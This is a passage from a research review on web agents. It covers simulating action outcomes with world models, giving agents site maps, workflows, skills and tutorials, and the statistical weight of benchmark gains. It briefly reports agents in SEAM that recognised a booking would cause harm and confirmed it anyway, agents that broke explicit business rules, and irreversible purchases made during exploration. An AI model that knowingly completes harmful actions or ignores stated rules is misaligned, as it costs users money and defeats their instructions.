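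Many sites already have an API, a way for other programs to use them, but Lù and colleagues point out that APIs usually offer fewer actions than the pages do. They also distinguish their proposal from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Under that protocol, each service defines its own functions, so an agent must specify a file differently for two similar code-hosting sites. The protocol also doesn't track the current state, so an agent would have to request the whole list of shoes again to sort it.

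For the flight from Montreal to Boston, such an interface could accept the departure date as a year, a month and a day. The agent would no longer need to know whether the site puts the month first, which way the calendar's arrows go or whether it has to press Apply. It would also have no coordinates to miscalculate. The site could also identify agents instead of blocking them with CAPTCHAs, and require the user's confirmation before a destructive action.

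Smaller changes already help a lot, as Elnaffar and Rashidi showed when they tested a redesigned shop. But a new interface, like that redesign, would remove both execution problems and gaps in site knowledge, so its success wouldn't show which had caused the failures.

A dedicated interface would still leave some failures in place. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) gave agents 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in a business program, each with rules about suppliers, deadlines and stock. Some agents used the program's API, some worked from a text description of its web pages, and some clicked at screen coordinates, all with the same tasks and the same automatic check. Agents that used the web pages or the screen cost several times as much to run, which favours a dedicated interface. Yet across all three groups, agents followed every rule in only 25.9% of trials.

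That average includes some very weak results from agents using the screen, so it doesn't show how well the API agents did on their own. Still, Rana and Ivanov conclude that even the best models consistently break explicit rules. Some of those rules were in the business records instead of the instructions, so an agent that searched poorly could have missed them. A cleaner interface might make those rules easier to find, but the agent would still have to apply them.

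Lù and colleagues offer no prototype because they think researchers, developers and users should design the interface together. They expect site owners to adopt it partly because it would let them queue agents and keep the site fast for people. Until many sites adopt it, agents will have to use existing pages. Even a perfect interface would accept the wrong date from an agent that had misread the user's request, or a second payment from an agent that never received confirmation of the first.

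## Whether simulating outcomes makes agents choose better

If agents choose badly because they don't foresee outcomes, showing them the likely result of each option before they click should help. Several research groups have built agents that use a language model to predict the result of each possible action, then take the action with the best predicted result. Most of these agents beat a plain agent, usually by a small margin. Part of the gain comes from comparing several actions, which an agent can do without predicting their results.

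### Training a predictor

Chae and colleagues first needed examples of what actions do on WebArena's sites. WebArena supplies only test tasks, so they had a language model write 870 new ones and had GPT-4o-mini attempt each one five times. This gave them about 14,000 steps, each consisting of an action and the page before and after it.

A program then matched the elements of each pair of pages and listed the ones that the action had added, deleted or changed. A language model turned the list into a short description. The agent's world model is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model trained to predict such descriptions from the user's task, the current page and the action.

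When the agent has to act, its main language model generates 20 suggestions, and the harness keeps the three most frequent. The world model describes what each would change. Another small model, the value function, scores each action by how close it would bring the agent to finishing the task. It learned this from Mind2Web recordings, where a step halfway through a successful session counts as 0.5. The agent takes the action

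â = arg maxᵢ V(I, oₜ, aᵢ, φ(I, oₜ, aᵢ)),

where I is the user's instruction, oₜ the current observation, aᵢ one of the candidate actions, φ the world model and V the value function. "Arg max" picks out the action with the highest score.

Suppose the agent has pressed "Pay now" for the flight to Boston and the page has frozen. The predictions and numbers in this table are invented:

| Candidate action | Suggestions out of 20 | Predicted change | Score |
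|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Pay now" again | 11 | The site charges the card again and books a second seat | 0.20 |
| Open "My bookings" | 6 | A list appears that shows whether the payment went through | 0.75 |
| Press Back | 3 | The passenger form returns, with no news of the payment | 0.35 |

The agent opens its bookings. The plain agent in the comparison takes the most frequent of its 20 suggestions, so it would pay again.

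The agent's choice depends on the prediction in the first row. If the world model had predicted "a confirmation page appears", the value function might have returned 0.95, and the agent would have bought a second ticket. That mistake is quite likely because this world model learned only from differences between pages, so its training data leaves out any charge that never shows up on the page.

### What the trained predictor added

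With at most five actions per task, the world model raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6%, or about 31 more tasks out of 812. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 9.4% to 13.5% overall, from 11.6% to 22.3% on the map site, but only from 18.8% to 19.3% on the shopping site. Chae and colleagues suggest that the shopping site is harder to predict because every search can bring up different products.

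The 50 wrong predictions that the researchers classified fit this explanation, since invented page contents were the most common error. In one case, the world model predicted specific items, including a BMW hoodie, that the page did not list. An invented product can make a useless click look like the right one. A vague prediction, such as a "comprehensive layout" of order-related functions, would fit several pages, so it gives the value function no reason to prefer one action over another. These 50 cases don't show how often the world model is wrong, because the researchers picked them for being wrong. The trained model's predictions covered 43% of the sentences about the next page, compared with 34% for GPT-4o's.

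The results on Mind2Web suggest that much of what the world model supplied was knowledge of particular sites. Chae and colleagues trained the world model on recordings from Mind2Web, then added it to Agent Workflow Memory, an agent that reuses routines from earlier tasks. They ran the agent on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Test tasks | Tasks completed, without and with the world model | Steps correct, without and with |
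|---|---|---|
| New tasks on sites from the training data | 15.3% → 25.4% | 62.8% → 67.0% |
| Tasks on new sites | 6.2% → 8.5% | 58.6% → 61.3% |
| Tasks on sites in new subject areas | 9.5% → 10.1% | 60.7% → 63.4% |

The gain in completed tasks was ten points on familiar sites and two or less elsewhere, whereas a general skill at foresight should have helped about equally in all three rows. The gains in correct steps were closer together, though, so the difference between familiar and unfamiliar sites may be smaller than it appears from completed tasks.

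Giving the world model screenshots also helped. On the familiar sites, the agent completed 23.7% of tasks with an even smaller world model that received only text, and 36.7% when that model also received a screenshot. Adding the screenshot raised the completion rate more than adding the text-based world model had.

### Eight tasks out of 200

To find out which part of the method helped, Chae and colleagues ran four versions of the agent on 200 WebArena tasks, with GPT-4o-mini suggesting the actions.

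| How the agent judged its candidate actions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Trained world model that describes changes | 44 (22.0%) |
| No prediction, only the current page and the action | 36 (18.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini as world model, with two examples and no training | 35 (17.5%) |
| Trained world model that writes out the whole next page | 29 (14.5%) |

The agent did no better with predictions from the untrained world model than with no predictions. The researchers take this as further evidence that language models have too little knowledge of how websites respond to actions.

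But the trained model beat the version without predictions by only eight tasks. If the two versions had attempted separate samples of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.04,

or four percentage points, which is as large as the difference itself. Gaps of this size often arise by chance.

The paper gives only the total number of tasks each version solved, but both versions attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more conclusive. If the trained version solved the same 36 tasks as the other version and eight more, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If it solved 20 tasks that the other version missed and missed 12 that the other solved, chance would produce a gap this large about a fifth of the time.

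The evidence against untrained models is even weaker, because it comes from a difference of only one task. By the same kind of calculation, GPT-4o-mini's predictions could plausibly have raised success by seven points or lowered it by eight.

Comparing several candidates probably helped more than predicting their outcomes. A plain GPT-4o-mini agent would solve about 23 of 200 tasks with this mix of sites, judging by its scores on each site in the full benchmark. This estimate is rough because the 200 tasks may have been easier than average. Scoring candidates without predictions raised the total to 36, and adding the trained predictions raised it to 44. Another test varied the number of candidates per step. Predictions can't affect the choice when there is only one candidate, and the complete agent then succeeded 7.1% of the time. It succeeded 17.1% of the time with three candidates and 20.5%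 with nine.

### WebDreamer

Gu et al. argue that a language model can predict what happens on a website without special training, because it has learned from web text how sites are organised and has the common sense to work out what most actions do. Their agent, WebDreamer, therefore prompts GPT-4o to suggest actions, drop the irrelevant ones and briefly describe what each of the rest would change. GPT-4o then rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The harness averages several ratings for each action and carries out the one with the highest score.

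| World model | VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks | Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain agent) | 41 solved (17.6%) | 26 solved (26.0%) | 21 solved (20.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 55 solved (23.6%) | 37 solved (37.0%) | 26 solved (25.0%) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40 solved (17.2%) | 31 solved (31.0%) | 20 solved (19.2%) |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 49 solved (21.0%) | 31 solved (31.0%) | 19 solved (18.3%) |
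| Dreamer-7B | 51 solved (21.9%) | 35 solved (35.0%) | 25 solved (24.0%) |

With GPT-4o as the world model, the agent solved 14 more tasks on VisualWebArena, 11 more on Online-Mind2Web and five more on Mind2Web-Live. (Another table in the paper gives 23.2% on VisualWebArena, a difference of one task.) None of these gains is conclusive alone, but together they raise the total from 88 to 118 out of 437 tasks. This gain of about seven points has a standard error of just under three, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

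The gain depends on the quality of the predictions. When Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, served as the world model, the agent did slightly worse than the plain agent on two of the three benchmarks. So it isn't enough to produce some text about each option before choosing. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, Gu et al. had GPT-4o score the actions directly, without imagining their results. This helped a little, but the agent still scored well below WebDreamer.

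Dreamer-7B is the same small model after training on 3.1 million interactions that a program collected by clicking and typing more or less at random on sites across the web. It performed nearly as well as GPT-4o on the two live benchmarks. Further training on each of VisualWebArena's sites raised the number of tasks completed there by three.

WebDreamer works best when it looks only one step ahead. When it looked two or three steps ahead, it still beat the plain agent on Online-Mind2Web, but by less. Gu et al. found that the model simulated follow-up actions that would complete the task, whether or not the predicted page offered them. On a flight site, it might simulate booking the right ticket after either a good or a bad first click, so both clicks would score well.

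Looking one step ahead also won't catch a mistake like the wrong date format, which shows only once the search results appear.

### Simulation in flight search

*SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested simulation on live flight searches. GPT-4o wrote 90 questions, each asking for a flight that met three to eight conditions. An agent running on GPT-4o answered 14.4% of them correctly when it followed its first plan, and 32.2% when it generated up to 20 plans, simulated their results and chose the best.

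Much of this improvement came from avoiding loops. The share of runs that ended because the agent kept repeating an action fell from 44.4% to 18.9%, and the share that produced any answer rose from 16.7% to 38.9%. Imagining the result of a click that has just failed may be enough to make an agent try something else. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of simulation from the effect of considering several plans, because the plain version considered only one.

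The same agent's other results were weaker. On 100 WebArena tasks, it solved 23 with simulation and 19 without. On a set of questions that required information from several websites, the simulating agent did worse with newer versions of GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues suspect that the newer versions respond differently to the same prompts. If so, some of the gain from simulation depends on how well the prompts suit the model.

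### Whether the two findings can both be right

Chae et al. found that an untrained model was no use as a world model, while Gu et al. found that one worked well. The simplest explanation is that Chae et al.'s 200 tasks were too few to reveal a real benefit. The set-ups also differed. Chae et al. used GPT-4o-mini as the untrained world model, which is weaker than the GPT-4o used in Gu et al.'s WebDreamer, though the two models had nearly the same coverage. WebDreamer also worked from screenshots instead of text and used GPT-4o to score the outcomes.

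The two groups may also have required different things of a prediction. Coverage measures how much of the next page a prediction describes, but an agent choosing between paying again and opening the list of bookings only needs to know which one charges the card. A model could miss two thirds of the next page and still predict the charge correctly.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* trains a model to describe such differences by rewarding it when a second model can match its description to the right one of two pages. This trained model scored 80.8% on the matching test, compared with 74.5% for Dreamer-7B and 70.2% for WebWorld-8B, the model from Xiao and colleagues. Its descriptions were also shorter than WebWorld-8B's, at about 92 tokens against 413.

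These descriptions also helped a model rank actions. On a test with one preferred action and four rejected ones, a small model trained to rank them put the preferred action first 55.8% of the time without predictions. That rose to 67.6% with WebWorld-8B's predictions and 72.7% with the new model's.

Finally, the paper tested complete agents on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, with GPT-4o suggesting and choosing the actions:

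| How GPT-4o chose each action | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Took its only suggestion | 23 (13.9%) |
| Ranked five suggestions | 36 (21.8%) |
| Ranked five suggestions with predicted outcomes | 47 (28.5%) |

Ranking added 13 solved tasks, and the predictions added another 11. The second gain is again small enough that it could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the result of the ranking test, which is less noisy.

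These results support part of each view. GPT-4o's own descriptions did no better than guessing on the matching test, so they were missing something. But the training didn't have to teach the model everything about websites. It used 30,920 comparisons, about a hundredth as many as the interactions used to train Dreamer-7B, and mostly rewarded the model for mentioning the right detail.

It is a little puzzling that WebDreamer gained so much from GPT-4o's descriptions if they are too vague to distinguish two pages. But the matching model gets only the description, while WebDreamer's scorer presumably also gets the action it is judging. A vague description may be enough when the scorer's input also includes the agent's next action, such as clicking "Electronics".

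The findings probably fit together best if general models know what common controls do but often leave out the detail that matters, and also lack some facts about particular sites. A good prompt helps with the first problem, and training on a site's own data helps with both. The predictors in both Chae and colleagues' WebArena tests and *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* learned from sessions on the same sites used to test them, so their predictions could pass on site knowledge, such as what a certain menu contains. To test foresight more fairly, researchers could train the predictor in the same way on other sites.

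### Trying the actions for real

An agent can also find out what its options do by trying them. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built an agent that does this on self-hosted sites. At each page, the language model suggests up to five actions and the harness carries them out. A model scores each resulting page from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to complete the task. The search continues from the most promising page and goes back when a path looks bad. It stops when a page scores high enough or after 20 pages, and the agent then returns to the best page.

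With GPT-4o, the search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena. The weaker Llama-3-70B gained more on VisualWebArena, from 7.6% to 16.7%.

Because the agent saw the real pages, these results roughly indicate how much perfect predictions would help. On WebArena, the gain was 4.2 points with real pages and 3.8 with the predicted pages used by Chae and colleagues. More accurate predictions might therefore have added little for GPT-4o. An agent that knows every outcome still fails if none of the actions it suggests is right, or if it misjudges which page is best. Both studies also limited the agent to five actions, which made some tasks impossible, so perfect predictions could help more if the agent were allowed more actions.

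Trying actions for real is slow. In Gu et al.'s comparison on VisualWebArena, this agent took an average of 749 to 972 seconds per task, depending on the site. WebDreamer took 179 to 234 seconds, and the plain agent took less than 90. On WebArena, Chae and colleagues measured 748 seconds for this agent and 140 for their own. Its model calls also cost 6.8 times as much, partly because they included images.

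The delay comes largely from returning to earlier pages, which requires the harness to reset the whole site and repeat the actions that led there. Repeating those actions can also fail. Chae and colleagues tried a version that explored real pages and found that reloading a page could change the numbers assigned to its elements, so an action saved during the search no longer pointed to the right button.

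A search can't reset a live site after trying an action. If one of the five suggested actions is "Pay now", the search has to buy the ticket to observe the result. Gu et al. list submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings among the actions on a single shopping site that a search can't easily undo. For this reason, they could not run the search on either live benchmark. On VisualWebArena, the search solved 61 tasks and WebDreamer solved 55, so simulation was slightly less accurate, but it was faster and avoided accidental purchases while evaluating actions.

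### Sending an action back for revision

WebDreamer always carries out its best candidate action, even if every candidate is bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called WAC that can revise weak candidates before acting. A world model predicts the result of each candidate, and a judge scores the candidate and explains the score. If no candidate scores high enough, the model that proposed them receives the judge's explanations and proposes new ones. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent takes the best action so far. The world model can also give advice before the first proposals, when the agent seems unsure.

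On the frozen payment page, the agent might suggest only two actions, pressing "Pay now" or pressing Enter. WebDreamer would have to take one of them. WAC could reject both because the first payment may have gone through, and the model might then suggest checking the bookings.

The measured gains are small. The researchers ran a plain agent, WebDreamer and WAC on the same model, Qwen3-VL-Plus:

| Agent | VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 300 tasks |
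|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 53 solved (22.7%) | 38 solved (12.7%) |
| WebDreamer | 53 solved (22.7%) | 44 solved (14.7%) |
| WAC | 57 solved (24.5%) | 48 solved (16.0%) |

Shen and colleagues also tested each addition separately on 56 tasks from a classified ads site. The plain agent solved 17 tasks (30.4%), WebDreamer 18, WebDreamer with revision 19, and the full WAC 20 (35.7%). Each version solved only one more task than the one before it.

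WebDreamer's result in the first table is more informative than WAC's because WebDreamer gained 14 tasks on VisualWebArena with GPT-4o but none with Qwen3-VL-Plus. With GLM-4.5V, it solved 19 of the 56 classified-ads tasks, while the plain agent solved 12 and WAC solved 21. The benefit of simulation seems to depend heavily on the model, and it isn't obvious which models will benefit.

It is also unclear whether revising one action works as well as comparing several. WAC solved 20 of the 56 tasks whether it began each step with one suggestion or several, so revision may work as a substitute with less computation. When Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini revise a single action based on its predicted result, success on the map site rose only from 11.6% to 13.4%, far below the 22.3% it reached by choosing among several. That version had no judge that could reject an action repeatedly, which may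 explain some of the difference.

None of these web studies used a model close to today's best. WAC solved 16.0% of Online-Mind2Web, where OpenAI reports 92.8% for GPT-5.4. Stronger models may already reason about outcomes before acting, in which case a separate simulation step would add less. But they may also predict outcomes more accurately, which would make the step more useful.

### Leaving the choice to the agent

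In all these web agents, the harness controls when to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let nine models choose whether to use a simulator. The tasks were to solve two grid puzzles, navigate a house, and control a robot arm, so the exact numbers may not carry over to websites. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were always right.

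| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Most models rarely used the simulator, and six of the nine did worse on average when they had it. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task and scored eight points lower. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, performance fell further.

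Since the predictions were perfect, the agents must have used them badly or wasted effort on them. Some kept replanning without making progress. The more often a model called the simulator in a task, the less likely it was to succeed, though this may be because models call it more when they are already stuck. The test may also have put simulation at a disadvantage, because in the paper's procedure each simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited steps. Even an agent that used the simulator well had fewer steps left for the task.

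Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. The models often used it to confirm a tentative answer, and simulating a wrong answer could produce a plausible video that seemed to support it. The researchers suggest having the agent simulate several possibilities and compare them instead.

WebDreamer and the agent built by Chae and colleagues already do this, because the harness simulates every candidate action and carries out the one with the highest score. In *SEAM*, by contrast, models recognised that a booking would cause harm and then confirmed it anyway. A harness that picks the action by its score prevents this, as long as the score reflects the harm.

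## Whether knowledge of the site removes the failures

World models helped most on sites they had learned from, so it may be simpler to give the agent facts about the site and skip the simulation. Researchers have given agents routines from earlier runs, maps of sites, ready-made skills and tutorials. Each has raised success rates, sometimes by ten points or more. But agents still fail many tasks after reaching the right page or running the right routine, and some of the gain depends little on knowledge of the particular site.

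### What each method would store about a date field

Suppose the airline's site puts the month first and keeps the old date until the user presses Apply. These entries are invented, but they follow the researchers' formats.

| Method | Stored item |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Set the departure date. "The page shows the search form. I need to enter the date." Type {date as MM/DD/YYYY} in {departure-field}. "The calendar shows the date. I need to confirm it." Click {apply-button}. |
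| Map | Search form → click "Departure" → search form with open calendar → click "Apply" → search form |
| Skill | set_departure_date(date), for pages whose address matches airline/search\*. 1. Click the input "depart" (opens the field). 2. Clear it and type the date (month first). 3. Click the button "Apply" (the old date stays until this click). |
| Tutorial | "To choose a departure date, select Departure and enter the month, day and year in that order. Select Apply to save the date." |

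The map is the least useful of these for dates. *WebNavigator*, which uses such maps, treats two pages as the same if they have the same address and the same arrangement of elements, so a form set to 4 March and one set to 3 April share a single entry. An agent with this map would find the calendar quickly but could still enter the wrong date by typing 04/03/2027, which can mean either day.

### Workflows from past successes

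In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a language model read records of completed tasks and extract recurring routines, called workflows. Each workflow covers part of a task, such as searching for a product, and uses placeholders for specific values, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". The harness then adds the site's workflows to the agent's instructions.

Without recorded examples, the agent can build workflows as it goes. After each task, a language model judges whether the run succeeded, and if it did, the workflows from that run go into the agent's memory for the next task. On WebArena's map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, then used that workflow as the start of a longer one for finding a zip code.

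With GPT-4, this agent completed 35.5% of WebArena tasks. An agent with the same view of each page but no workflows completed 15.0%, and one with 14 workflows written by human experts completed 33.0%. But many WebArena tasks share a template, so an agent that learns during the test may get a near copy of a task it has just done. When Wang and colleagues kept only one task per template, the first agent completed 33.2% and the agent without workflows completed 20.5%. The gain shrank from about 20 points to 13, so repetition explains some of it but not most.

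The method depends on the judge recognizing failed runs. Wang and colleagues note that some workflows came from failed runs, and that these wrong workflows can make the agent perform worse. A flight search for 3 April with the day wrongly typed first still ends on a normal page of results, so a careless judge could pass it, and the agent would then keep making the same mistake.

They also turned workflows into functions that run from start to finish, but the agent called these functions in only 18.5% of tasks. Such functions can fail when the page changes partway through. For example, when a flight-booking function types "New York", a list of nearby airports opens, and the function can't choose one because its actions were set before the list appeared.

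### A map of the site

In *WebNavigator*, a program explores each site before the agent gets any tasks, without needing a language model. It clicks the links and buttons on the home page and records the page that follows each click. It then does the same on each new page, but tries only the elements that weren't on the previous page.

During a task, the agent describes the page it needs, such as "page to edit product information". A search finds the 30 stored screenshots that best match the description, and a model picks one. The harness then takes the shortest recorded route to that page.

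With GPT-4o, the agent completed 49.9% of WebArena tasks, compared with 42.9% for AgentOccam, an earlier agent that the researchers ran on the same model. On tasks that involve several sites, the agent completed 50.0% and AgentOccam completed 25.0%. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the map may not be the only reason for the higher scores.

A cleaner test changed only the depth of the map for WebArena's discussion forum. The agent completed 63.2% of the forum tasks with a map one click deep, 70.8% with one two clicks deep and 75.5% with one four clicks deep. This is good evidence that some failures come from not knowing where things are on the site.

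*WebChallenger* (2026) also explores sites in advance, but it stores short summaries of the sections of each page. The agent skims the summaries and opens only the sections that matter for the task.

### Skills the agent can run or read

A skill in *WebXSkill* combines a short program with an explanation of each step. A language model extracts the skills from practice runs on invented tasks, 2,500 of them for WebArena. The researchers then run each skill and discard the ones that fail. When the agent opens a page, the harness offers it up to 20 skills that match the page's address. The agent can have the harness run a skill, or it can follow the steps itself.

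| How GPT-5 used skills | WebArena, 154 tasks | WebVoyager, 11 live sites |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 59.7% | 71.9% |
| The harness ran them | 69.5% | 86.1% |
| The agent followed them as instructions | 68.8% | 82.7% |
| The agent followed skills from WebArena's sites | | 85.1% |

Testing the skills matters, because without it the agent completed only 55.2% of the WebArena tasks, slightly fewer than with no skills.

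An agent that follows the steps itself can correct for an incomplete skill. In one run, the agent used a skill to change the shipping address on an order, but the skill didn't cover the menu for selecting the state. The agent noticed that the state was still wrong, reopened the form and selected New York.

None of this shows whether skills stop agents from failing at date pickers on live flight sites. The researchers left out Google Flights and Booking.com, where earlier agents had a lot of trouble with dates, because site changes or CAPTCHAs had made the tasks invalid.

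### Tutorials for a world model

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined site knowledge with simulation. They collected more than 30,000 passages from official manuals and the how-to site WikiHow. For each task, a language model rewrites the request as a fuller question, so "Fork ChatGPT" becomes a question about copying that project on GitLab. A search retrieves passages, and the model ranks them by relevance. The world model uses the most relevant ones to predict where each candidate action would lead, and the model then ranks the candidates by comparing their predicted results.

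With the date tutorial above, the world model could predict, rather than guess, that typing 04/03/2027 will bring up flights for 3 April.

The researchers tested this on 113 WebArena tasks that had suitable tutorials:

| Model | Plain agent | Agent reads tutorials | WebDreamer, no tutorials | World model reads tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.8% | 22.4% | 24.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 30.7% | 29.8% | 33.2% |
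| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.9% | 32.8% | 31.9% | 34.6% |

The combination did best with every model, but it completed only about two to five more tasks than the next best method. The comparison also lacks an agent that uses tutorials to choose among several actions without predicting anything.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, added that agent, but used desktop programs instead of websites and gave each task its own tutorial. When the model proposing actions and the model choosing among them both had the tutorial, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 57.4% of 360 everyday tasks within 50 steps. Adding predictions in the style of Mei and colleagues lowered this to between 51.5% and 54.0%, depending on how far ahead the predictions went. With the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, predictions made almost no difference.

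The tutorials helped most with unfamiliar software. They raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 65.1% to 71.0% on the everyday tasks and from 30.4% to 48.3% on 169 tasks in specialised scientific programs. We would expect this pattern if the agent lacked knowledge of the specialised programs.

### What still fails

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, *WebNavigator* completed 63.3% of WebArena. Most of its failures (58.7%) came after the agent had reached the right page, and only 12.4% came from choosing the wrong page or finding none. Eliminating those navigation failures would raise the success rate by at most about 4.6 percentage points. Another 9.1% of the failures came from running out of steps, and 19.8% from faults in the benchmark or the environment.

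When an agent fails after reaching the right page, the paper attributes the failure to the model's reasoning. Some of these failures may instead come from missing knowledge of the site, since the map covers only how to get from one page to another. An agent could reach the right form but fail because it doesn't know that it must press Apply, and the paper would count this as a reasoning failure.

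The skills in *WebXSkill* do cover what happens within a page, but the remaining failures look similar. In 38% of the roughly 47 WebArena tasks that GPT-5 failed when the harness ran the skills, the skills ran correctly, but the agent then made a mistake in a later step or gave the wrong answer. In another 36%, the agent used none of the available skills.

Some failures come from the skills themselves. On WebArena's content management site, only 52% of skill runs finished without an error, compared with 96% on the shopping site. But many of the errors were harmless, because the skill had already done its work and failed only on a last click meant to close a menu.

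### The costs of gathering and keeping site knowledge

Exploring a live site carries the same risk as trying out actions during a task, because nobody can reset the site afterwards. A click might hold a seat, send a message or delete an account. *WebNavigator* guards against this with a block list of text patterns for elements that the exploring program must not click. Someone has to write that list before the program knows the site, so they have to predict what a button will do from its label. This is easy for "Delete account" but much harder for a "Continue" button that completes a booking.

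Learning from real tasks carries a similar risk. Chae and colleagues point out that an agent collecting experience by trial and error could book a non-refundable ticket.

The computing cost is small by comparison. Mapping WebArena's copy of GitLab took more than five hours but cost about $0.90, and mapping the map site took two minutes. For the 136 live sites in Online-Mind2Web, the researchers saved time by exploring only the pages within one click of each home page.

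Stored knowledge also goes out of date. To refresh a map, the program in *WebNavigator* revisits every stored page and repeats every stored action, which carries the same risks again on a live site. *MAGNET* (2026) addresses the problem in apps by keeping its workflows abstract, so they still apply after an update changes the details.

The programs in *WebXSkill* refer to particular elements in a page's code. If a redesign removes one of those elements, the harness stops offering the skill, which is a fairly safe failure. A change in the site's rules is more dangerous. If the airline switched its date field to put the day first, every element would still be there and the skill would keep typing the month first.

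An agent starts with no knowledge of a new site. If it learns from its own successes but never gets past a date picker, for example, it has no success to learn from. Manuals aren't always available either. Mei and colleagues found suitable tutorials for only 113 of WebArena's 301 task types, all of them on the GitLab copy and the content management site.

A model with web search may be able to write the missing tutorials. Nguyen and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash each task and a screenshot of the starting screen and had it write instructions. On 110 everyday tasks, agents did about as well with these tutorials as with ones that people had checked (75.0% and 74.5%). But the tasks used common software with plenty of guides online, which a small airline's booking form probably lacks.

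### Whether the two gaps are one

An agent that doesn't know a site's date format will mispredict what typing a date does there. Someone could therefore argue that agents fail to foresee outcomes only because they don't know the site.

The Mind2Web results from Chae and colleagues seem to support this. The gain in completed tasks from their world model was 10.1 points on familiar sites, 2.3 on new sites and 0.6 in new subject areas.

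Nguyen and colleagues tested this more directly by varying tutorials and foresight separately. To provide foresight, they ran each candidate action on the real system, saved the resulting screens, and then restored the earlier state. The table shows Qwen3-VL-32B's success within 50 steps, with the 15-step result in brackets.

| | No look ahead | True screens for two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorial | 47.4% (43.8%) | 50.6% (48.0%) |
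| Tutorial | 57.4% (51.7%) | 57.7% (51.6%) |

Showing agents the true screens their actions would lead to helped by three or four points without a tutorial and not at all with one. If failing to foresee outcomes and lacking knowledge of the site were separate problems, the screens should have helped about as much in both cases. The tutorials apparently provided whatever the screens did, and a good deal more.

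This evidence is limited because the tutorials were specific to each task, so they supplied a plan as well as facts about the software. The agents also made poor use of the true screens. In the failed runs, they most often misjudged whether the task was complete, and next most often failed to recognise which future showed progress. Agents with better judgement might have gained more from foresight, with or without a tutorial. All the models also came from one family.

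In the same Mind2Web test, the gain in correct steps was 2.7 points on unfamiliar sites, about two thirds of the 4.2-point gain on familiar ones. This is the first reason to treat the two gaps as separate.

The gain in completed tasks shrank more because a task counts only if every step is right. If a typical task has seven steps, the improvement on familiar sites should multiply the completion rate by

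(67.0 / 62.8)⁷ ≈ 1.57,

which would take it from 15.3% to about 24%. The actual figure was 25.4%. On new sites, the same calculation predicts a rise from 6.2% to 8.5%, which is exactly what happened. The smaller gain there therefore comes largely from a lower starting point. Only the result for new subject areas is worse than expected, at 10.1% instead of about 13%.

Much of what researchers call site knowledge also works on other sites. On WebVoyager, GPT-5 did slightly better with instructions learned on WebArena's sites than with ones learned on the sites in the test. Wang and colleagues found something similar in new subject areas on Mind2Web, where workflows picked at random from other subjects raised the share of correct steps from 18.6% to 32.6%, and workflows learned during the test raised it to 35.5%. The 18.6% comes from a different agent, so the workflows may not explain the whole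 rise. Facts about one site can't have helped much on another, so the agents probably benefited from general routines, such as opening a field before typing in it.

Another result, from Mei and colleagues, is probably not evidence for two gaps, although it could be read as showing that the models could foresee outcomes but didn't know the sites. Three models had to choose between two possible next pages, and they picked the right one 77% to 86% of the time. When the same models had to plan a whole task, only 50% to 65% of their plans fitted the site, compared with 85% to 95% when they had tutorials.

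However, guessing gives 50% on a choice between two pages. A model that knew 54% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 77%, and one that knew 72% would score 86%. If we correct for guessing, the models did about as well at prediction as at planning. The improvement with tutorials is also partly a result of the scoring method, because the judge compared the plans with tutorials of the same kind.

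One of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right page 81% of the time. It had scored close to chance on a test that Chae and colleagues built in almost the same way. Mei and colleagues left out the beginning and end of each run, which may have made their test easier, but that hardly seems enough to explain such a large difference.

The strongest reason to treat the two gaps separately is that an agent can have all the facts and still not consider the outcome of its action. More site knowledge wouldn't have helped the agents in *SEAM*, which had already read the record that should have stopped the booking. An agent can also predict some outcomes on a site it has never seen, as the payment button example shows.

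For the date format, failing to foresee the outcome and not knowing the site seem to be the same gap, because either a tutorial or an accurate preview would supply the missing fact. For the payment button, the agent needs to stop and consider what it already knows, and a description of the site may not make it do that. A fairer test on websites would repeat the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues with tutorials that state a site's rules but leave out the steps of the task.

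## Orders, payments and other actions that are hard to undo

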